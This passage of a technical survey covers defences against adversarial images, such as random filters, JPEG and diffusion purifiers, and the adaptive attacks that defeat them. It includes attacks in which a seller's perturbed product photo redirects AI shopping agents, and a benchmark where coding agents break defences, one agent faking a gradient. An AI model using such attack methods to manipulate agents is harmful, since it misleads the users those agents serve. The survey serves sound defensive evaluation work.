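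Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind, using only differentiable filters and an automatic search for good settings. It labelled 89.0% of clean Imagenette pictures correctly and 70.8% under the usual EOT attack. Under a better attack, accuracy was 6.3%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. The new attack averages the logits over the filter's random choices first, giving F, and then maximises

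max F_j − F_y, over all wrong classes j

This makes the gradient much less noisy than averaging separate cross-entropy losses does. The attack also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. All of these changes strengthened the attack. Without the carry-over, for example, accuracy fell only to 51%.

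The defence did better on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was 81.1% on clean pictures and 29.9% under the new attack with a budget of 8/255. But networks trained on adversarial images reached 45% to 47% without a filter. Four months later, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still described BaRT as one of the few defences that withstand attacks tailored to them.

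### What the randomness contributes

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, 2022) tested whether attacks on earlier random filters had needed EOT. They repeated published attacks with only one random draw per step. Against Guo and colleagues' defence, the original attack had computed 30,000 gradients per picture and always succeeded. The repeated attack computed 1,000 and succeeded on 99.0% of pictures. Against random resizing and padding, 200 gradients per picture were enough for 100% success. The filter makes new random choices at every step of an iterative attack, so taking many small steps does much of the averaging that EOT would do.

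Filters with more randomness confuse the classifier on clean pictures, so the designer retrains it on filtered ones until it gives the same answer whatever the filter does. The randomness then no longer protects the classifier. Gao and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which each picture is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier uses the sign of x to choose the class, and the filter adds a random number with a mean of 1.

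The table gives the results of their formulas for a budget of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the filter's random number. The last column shows the share of correctly labelled pictures that are still labelled correctly under attack, which is the measure Gao and colleagues use.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct pictures that stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
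| Filter, original classifier | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Filter, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Filter, retrained, vote over many runs | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Accuracy under attack is never higher with the filter than without it. The share in the last column rises with the filter only because the filter causes many pictures to be misclassified before the attack starts, and the share excludes those pictures. Retraining and voting remove this increase. Gao and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness of such filters to these errors.

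The same trade-off appeared on Imagenette with up to six of BaRT's filters. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%.

### Attackers who do not know the filter

Defenders can fairly object that many real attackers know less than this. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) sums up earlier evidence that random filters work against black-box and grey-box attacks and fail only against white-box ones. Gao and colleagues agree that a random filter hampers an attacker who knows little about it and can send only a few queries, because it adds noise to the answers the attacker relies on. *Shield* (2018) proposes a defence based on JPEG, but presents compression as only one of several layers, and one that takes little computation. The white-box results do not refute this modest claim.

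How long the advantage lasts depends on how well the filter stays hidden. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposed hiding the filter in scrambled circuitry and requiring a secret key to use it, so that attackers could neither query nor approximate it. But Gao and colleagues cite work in which attackers inferred a system's preprocessing from its outputs. Attackers can then run the filter on their own computers and average over its choices, unless the defender keeps changing the range of choices. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which deals with files rather than images, notes that attackers can often guess the preprocessing well enough because few methods are common. For example, an attacker who suspects JPEG compression only has to try different quality settings.

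Athalye and Carlini go further and reject tests in which the attacker does not know that a defence exists. Carlini and Wagner had defined such an attacker only to show that some defences failed against even an extremely weak one. Any serious attacker would consider that a filter might be in use, and even a black-box attacker may know its type and lack only the exact settings.

### Shopping agents and robots

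Recent attacks on AI agents show both how much a filter helps when the attacker doesn't know about it and how much of that protection an adaptive attacker can undo. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, attacked agents that shop on a user's behalf by looking at screenshots. The attacker, a seller, controls one of five product photos and may change its pixels by up to 8/255. The attack, PRAC, increases the share of the model's attention (the weights that determine how much each part of the screenshot influences the output) that falls on the attacker's photo, without aiming at a particular answer. It takes 2,500 steps and averages over all five positions on the page, because the seller does not know where the photo will appear.

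The table shows the percentage of the time that four openly available models chose the attacker's product. JPEG compression was set to quality 75. For the last column, Seip and Hein optimised the photos using a smooth approximation of JPEG, then tested them with real JPEG. This method is similar to BPDA, but uses the approximation in both the forward and backward passes.

| Model | Clean photo | PRAC | PRAC, then JPEG | PRAC computed through JPEG |
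|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5 | 93.3 | 21.6 | 53.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9 | 82.5 | 22.2 | 32.4 |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2 | 97.7 | 19.2 | 34.4 |
| EvoCUA | 21.6 | 75.4 | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| Mean | 20.8 | 87.2 | 22.6 | 41.3 |

An agent with no preference picks any one of five products 20% of the time, so JPEG cut the original attack almost to chance. Optimising through JPEG recovered 44% of the lost success on Qwen3-VL, but only 29% on average. Seip and Hein conclude that JPEG is not a reliable defence, and they are right, because an attacker who doubles a product's chance of selection gains a great deal. But the filter still halved the attack's success. An attacker could do at least as well as the adaptive result, and perhaps better, because they tried only one approximation of JPEG. *Obfuscated Gradients* found that an attack can be much weaker when it uses an approximation in both passes than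 when it uses one in the backward pass alone.

Here too, JPEG may make the agents worse at ordinary tasks. It changed some pixels by about 101 levels out of 255, far more than the attacker's 8, and an agent has to read small text. Seip and Hein did not measure this effect. They dismissed filters based on generative models as too slow and untested on screenshots, but *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) has since tested some on simulated shop pages.

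*DRIFT* (2026) found a similar pattern for a visible-patch attack on models that control robots. JPEG at quality 50 held the attack's success rate to 2%, but optimising the attack through JPEG raised it to 28.7%. A stronger attack may succeed without being optimised through the filter. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) allowed changes of 16/255, twice PRAC's limit, and its attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time after JPEG at quality 75, a light blur or moderate noise.

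### Language models that write the attacks

An adaptive attack takes skill, because the attacker has to understand the filter and find a good substitute for it. If AI agents can do this, defenders can rely less on attackers' lack of skill. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of published defences, including filters, and asked them to produce adversarial images. A combination of their strongest agents broke 87% of defences rewritten as clean exercises for students, but 37% of those in researchers' original code. Claude Opus 4, the best single model they name, broke 79% and 30%.

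An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes a test with 24 exercises and 51 original implementations, and counts a defence as broken if accuracy falls below half its clean value. The agent first gets the defence to run, then makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, and extends that to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 31 of the original implementations passed the first step, 22 the second, 13 the third and 11 the fourth.

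The agent could not get 20 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, most often because a defence altered the picture with complicated ordinary Python code, which the agent struggled to rewrite as operations on whole arrays of numbers. Of the 31 that ran, it found no way to differentiate nine and produced a useless gradient for another nine. In one case it made up a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. An attack cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence, depending on the model. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and coding agents have become much more capable since, so the success rates are best taken as a minimum for current agents.

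### Signs of misleading gradients

An attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none does. High accuracy under an adaptive attack may therefore mean only that the attack was poor. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest the gradients are misleading. Three are failures of the usual checks on an attack's strength: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, a larger budget does not raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit does not succeed every time. The other two are:

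- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker does and more.
- Random search, for example 100,000 random perturbations within the budget, finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none.

The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported one of these signs but did not act on it. Its adversarially trained network was 80% accurate under the paper's white-box attack but only 67% accurate on adversarial images computed on another network.

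The list does not catch every case. The results for BaRT suggest also comparing any elaborate substitute with the identity, and using exact gradients wherever the filter has them. They also show that a standard tool can mislead. AutoAttack, even with averaging over random choices, left Sitawarin and colleagues' defence at 85.5% on Imagenette, because most of its attacks stop at the first wrong label, which may be luck when the filter is random. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) likewise warns that subtle differences in an attack's implementation can decide whether it works.

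## Cleaning images with generative models

JPEG and the smoothing filters discard detail by a fixed rule. Purification instead uses a generative model, a network trained on clean pictures to produce new ones like them. The filter uses this model to rebuild the incoming picture as a similar, natural-looking one. If natural pictures never contain patterns like the perturbation, the rebuilt picture shouldn't contain it either. It can also keep the sharp edges and fine texture that smoothing destroys. Training the model requires no examples of attacks, and the defender can put it in front of an existing classifier without retraining the classifier.

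### From autoencoders to diffusion models

An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) used autoencoders trained on clean pictures to rebuild slightly altered pictures and to reject those that changed too much when rebuilt. Carlini and Wagner broke it within months. Defense-GAN (2018) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. Given an input picture x, the filter searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and passes G(z) to the classifier. Athalye and colleagues only partly broke this defence. Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser learned to undo perturbations rather than generate pictures, and projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks defeated it.

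*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares several generative models as filters for a classifier that decides whether the person in a photo wears glasses. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 of the full range and used BPDA, averaging over any randomness. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Generative model | Clean | Under attack |
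|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| GAN, code found by search | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| GAN, code from an encoder network, then search | 99.4 | 26.4 |
| GAN, code from an encoder network | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Diffusion model | 93.8 | 90.6 |

The three models with the highest clean accuracy gave the least protection. A model that can reproduce every detail of its input will also reproduce the perturbation, so a purifier must discard some information before rebuilding the image. A diffusion model does this by adding noise.

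### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, developers add Gaussian noise of many strengths to clean pictures and teach a network to estimate that noise. The finished model generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Nie and colleagues called their defence DiffPure. It starts from the incoming picture x:

1. Add noise up to a level t between 0 and 1, in a single calculation: xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ξ. Here ξ is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 at t = 0 to almost 0 at t = 1.
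2. Run the denoising network from level t back to 0 in small steps. Each step removes some of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Classify the result.

At t = 0.1, a typical setting for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.90 under the usual noise schedule. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels relative to the picture, more than five times an attack budget of 8/255.

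Nie and colleagues proved that noise makes the distributions of clean and adversarial pictures more alike, but their theorem doesn't specify how much noise is enough for a defense. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Changing each by 8 levels produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 443 levels, while noise with a standard deviation of 43 typically moves the picture by only 43 levels along any one direction. The noise hides the perturbation in each pixel, but the perturbation is still about ten times as strong as the noise along the perturbation's own direction. The denoiser can remove the perturbation only because it doesn't look like part of a natural picture, so an attacker who knows about the denoiser can look for perturbations that do.

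*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also argues that clean and adversarial images remain noticeably different after noise is added. The researchers fine-tuned a diffusion model to turn the noisy adversarial image back into the clean one. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack by 4.4 points on average.

Raising t to 0.3 would increase the noise to about 157 levels, which hides the perturbation better but also hides much of the picture. Nie and colleagues derived an upper limit on the distance between the purified picture and the clean one, equal to the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t. This limit is lowest at t = 0, when the filter does nothing, so it describes the damage purification can do but not its benefit.

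In their tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as t rose. Accuracy under attack rose until t reached a value between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the type of attack, and then fell. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a stronger attack and found the peak at about 0.2. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), low values of t are vulnerable partly because a short denoising process makes the gradients easier to compute. To avoid choosing a single noise level, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combine a version rebuilt from strong noise, which has lost more of the perturbation, with one rebuilt from weak noise, which has kept more detail.

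### What makes purifiers hard to test

Every denoising step is a pass through a large network, and ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of all the steps. With 40 GB of memory, Lee and Kim could compute gradients through at most 20 steps, but DiffPure takes 100 on CIFAR-10. Testers have four main ways around this:

- BPDA with the identity function ignores the purifier in the backward pass. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this works much better on mean filters, blur and JPEG. Those filters leave a clean picture almost unchanged, while diffusion purifiers alter even clean pictures substantially.
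- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, gets the gradient by solving a second equation. It needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on a numerical solver.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, for example five, and backpropagates through those.
- Gradient checkpointing stores only the picture between steps and recomputes everything else when it is needed. The gradient is exact, and the computation takes about twice as long.

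Even with enough memory, a strong attack takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged 20 runs of the purifier at each step. With 100 denoising steps per run, the attack must differentiate through 400,000 denoising steps for every picture. Most tests on CIFAR-10 therefore use only about 500 pictures, so their results are uncertain by roughly 4 percentage points either way.

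The purifier also draws new noise on each run, so testers have to specify whether the system uses a single run or combines several. As with other random filters, a vote over many runs nearly always gives the most common single-run answer.

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) treat the average over infinitely many runs as the system's true answer and estimate it from 50 runs. For DiffPure, averaging 50 runs instead of using one raised clean accuracy from 88.8% to 93.3% and accuracy under an L2 attack from 70.0% to 77.6%, but lowered accuracy under an L∞ attack from 43.5% to 41.8%. The two attack results would be expected if most runs were right under the L2 attack and wrong under the L∞ attack.

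A tester who relies on single runs can also overrate an attack. *DiffAttack* reported that its attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues regenerated the attack and ran each adversarial image through the purifier 50 times, accuracy was 61.6%.

AutoAttack has a version for random defences, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) points out that this version was sometimes weaker than the standard one in Nie and colleagues' tests. Most later studies of purifiers use PGD with averaging.

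### Lower accuracy under stronger attacks

Nie and colleagues reported an accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. This was 5.4 percentage points higher than the best comparable network trained on adversarial images without extra data. The table shows how the same defence did under other attacks, always with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. All the attacks average over the purifier's randomness.

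| Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Tested by | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Identity | Nie and colleagues | 81.4 |
| PGD | Adjoint method | Lee and Kim | 74.4 |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | Nie and colleagues | 70.6 |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate process | Lee and Kim | 63.6 |
| PGD | Surrogate process | Lee and Kim | 46.8 |
| PGD | Exact, by checkpointing | Du and colleagues | 41.8 |

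The quality of the gradient mattered most. With PGD, switching from the adjoint method to the surrogate process lowered the defence's score by 27.5 points. The last 5 points could be due to chance, since the two teams used different images and Du and colleagues combined 50 runs.

Li and colleagues, who also used exact gradients, measured 45.8%. Doubling the number of attack steps or averaged runs didn't lower this further, so PGD of this kind may be close to its limit. Other kinds of attack can still do more damage. Wesego and Rooshenas cite one called DiffBreak, which adds smooth, low-frequency perturbations and makes standard diffusion purification collapse.

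Better gradients also cast doubt on randomness as an explanation of why purification works. Nie and colleagues tried a version that adds no fresh noise while denoising. Its accuracy under attack was only 39.9%, and they thought the missing randomness made it more vulnerable. When Li and colleagues tested a similar version with exact gradients, it scored 41.2%, less than 5 points below the usual version. Most of the apparent benefit of randomness probably came from the weakness of the earlier attack.

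Testing with a weak attack can lead a developer to choose the wrong design. GDMP is a purifier that steers the rebuilt image towards the input to preserve its content. Lee and Kim found that, under BPDA, accuracy was between 74% and 76% with or without this guidance. Under an attack with surrogate gradients, accuracy was 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% when the guidance compared pixels and 6.9% when it compared structure. The version that compared structure had the highest accuracy on clean images, 93.8%, so it would have looked like the best choice to anyone who tested only with BPDA.

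Du and colleagues also tested a purifier based on an energy-based model, which rebuilds the picture over 1,500 small random steps. Its accuracy was 49.8% against attacks using BPDA and 6.1% against attacks using exact gradients. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, they lowered DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 from the published 40.9% to 22%. They used only 100 pictures, so the true figure could be between about 15% and 31%.

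Purification has lost its early lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In Lee and Kim's tests, a network trained on adversarial images reached 66.0% accuracy under PGD without a filter. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of a larger network of this type lowered its accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, whereas Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped. Lee and Kim also proposed a purifier that repeats the process eight times, mostly with weak noise at first, and measured 55.8% accuracy with it. They didn't design a new attack for it, so this figure may be too high as well.

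### Compression models that invent detail

Diffusion purifiers are slow. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim's purifier needs over an hour for 100 pictures on one graphics card, while CRDR, a learned compression model, needs 1.5 seconds. A learned compression model is a neural network that encodes a picture and rebuilds it in a single pass. Developers can train it for low distortion, so that each rebuilt picture is close to its original, and for realism, so that the rebuilt pictures as a group resemble natural ones. When compression discards the texture of a tree's leaves, a model trained only for low distortion tends to produce a blur, while one also trained for realism fills in plausible leaves.

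CRDR has an adjustable realism setting, so Räber and colleagues could compare low and high realism in the same network. They ran a PGD attack through the filter with a budget of 4/255, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50 classifier. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 36.1 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 23.3 |
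| 100 | 8.2 | 20.8 |
| 400 | 7.7 | 19.2 |

Part of the high-realism version's advantage comes from better accuracy on clean images. But it also keeps a larger share of that accuracy after 400 attack steps, 31% compared with 17% for the low-realism version. Most of the paper's other results use only 10 attack steps, including a comparison in which CRDR's 35.9% comes close to DiffPure's 38.7%. These 10-step results are best read as comparisons between filters, not as estimates of security.

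The authors ran several tests to see whether masked gradients explain the advantage. They first raised the perturbation budget to 16/255 and used 400 steps. High-realism CRDR fell to 1.3%, which is expected if its gradients are informative. An older compression model, Hyperprior, stayed at 77.8%. Replacing its gradients with random numbers gave almost the same result, 76.6%, so its real gradients had been useless to the attacker.

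They then replaced the filter's gradient with that of either the identity function or a network trained to imitate the filter. At 4/255 with 10 steps, this cut Hyperprior's accuracy from 78.8% to 10.9% with the identity function and 1.0% with the network. For high-realism CRDR, both substitutes made the attack weaker. Accuracy was 56.4% with the identity function and 47.6% with the network, compared with 35.9% with the true gradient.

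The third test measured how much the loss varies around an attacked picture, because gradient attacks work poorly on a jagged loss surface. The standard deviation was 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with low realism and 0.32 with high realism. The filter makes the surface rougher, and at 16/255 attacks through the imitation network were sometimes stronger than attacks using the true gradient, so some masking remains. Realism doesn't add to this masking, so Räber and colleagues are probably right that realism itself makes the attacker's task harder, though an accuracy of 19% is still poor protection.

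Two extensions of the idea failed. Compressing a picture several times in a row appeared more robust largely because it masked gradients, and accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker computed gradients through fewer rounds. Putting CRDR in front of eleven already robust networks lowered the accuracy of every one.

### Purifiers for agents that read web pages

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* introduces AgenticPure, a test of purifiers that clean images before an AI agent sees them. The agent is built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. In one task, it must pick a requested product from five on a 960 × 540 pixel shopping page. In the other, it answers questions about text in photographs from the TextVQA dataset.

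On the shopping pages, the attacker may change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255. The change is visible, but people can still recognise the products. An attacker who doesn't know the filter prepares eight perturbations per page, three of them "hardened" (optimised to survive JPEG, rescaling, noise and blur). Each filter's score comes from the perturbation that harms it most. An attacker who knows the filter then runs 60 more gradient steps through it, using BPDA for JPEG and exact gradients for the purifiers.

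The main purifier, DC-4, is a fast version of Pei and colleagues' *Divide and Conquer*. It adds noise at level 0.4 to the 15% of the page where the model's activations are strongest and at level 0.2 elsewhere, then denoises in four steps instead of 200. A run takes about 1 second instead of 46. The table shows results in per cent on 60 attacked pages, with 95% intervals in brackets. The clean cost, in points, was measured on 200 clean pages.

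| Filter | Clean cost | Attacker doesn't know the filter | Attacker knows the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.5) | 40.0 (28.3 to 51.7) | 8.3 (1.7 to 16.7) |
| Added Gaussian noise | 3.4 (0.3 to 6.8) | 39.6 (28.3 to 51.3) | 12.1 (5.0 to 20.0) |
| Diffusion, t = 0.2 everywhere | 4.0 (1.0 to 7.5) | 85.0 (75.0 to 93.3) | 50.8 (38.3 to 63.3) |
| DC-4 | 3.0 (−0.3 to 6.5) | 87.5 (79.2 to 94.2) | 57.5 (45.0 to 70.0) |
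| DC-4 with stronger noise | 5.3 (1.5 to 9.3) | 89.2 (81.7 to 95.8) | 80.8 (70.8 to 90.0) |

DC-4 does far better than JPEG against both attackers when the two filters lose the same accuracy on clean images. Against an attacker who doesn't know the filter, DC-4 also did better on 273 pages with other kinds of product, where it kept 83.2% and the best simple filter with a similar loss on clean images kept 44.0%.

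The figures in the last column are upper limits on the accuracy a defender can count on, because a better attack can only lower them. The paper continued the attack to 180 steps, with one fresh start, on 20 pages. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.0% for the purifier with t = 0.2 everywhere, so 60 steps had not been enough. For DC-4 it fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%. JPEG's figure is also an upper limit, but at 8.3% it cannot fall much further, so better attacks are more likely to narrow the gap between JPEG and the purifiers than to widen it.

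The overall noise level explains most of the purifiers' success. When the attacker didn't know the filter, raising the noise level t from 0.1 to 0.2 increased accuracy on adversarial images from 51.7% to 85.0%, and the accuracy loss on clean images grew from 1.0 to 4.0 points. At t = 0.4, accuracy on adversarial images was 81.7% and the loss on clean images was 15.5 points. Adding stronger noise to the important regions, as Pei and colleagues proposed, brought no clear benefit. Removing this step from DC-4 lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 9.2. A purifier that estimates the right noise level for each picture reached 56.7%, while a fixed level with the same loss on clean images reached 75.0%. The purifier barely raised its estimate when the attacker used a smooth perturbation.

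Diffusion models usually work at a fixed size, here 256 × 256 pixels, and existing purifiers shrink the input to fit. On a shopping page, that would shrink a letter from 15 pixels wide to 4. In the TextVQA task, shrinking the photographs lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points (29.5 to 42.0). Accuracy fell by 4.0 points (0.5 to 7.6) when DC-4 cleaned overlapping tiles at the original resolution and took a vote over 20 runs. It fell by 10.8 points with the average score of four runs.

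On TextVQA, the results for JPEG also depended on which qualities the attacker had prepared for. With a budget of 8/255 and perturbations hardened against JPEG qualities from 60 to 95, accuracy was 66.9% after filtering at quality 20. Adding one perturbation hardened against qualities from 10 to 95 lowered this to 57.1%, a drop of 9.8 points (5.0 to 15.1), though the attacker still didn't know which filter was in use. At quality 50, close to the range already covered, the extra perturbation lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points.
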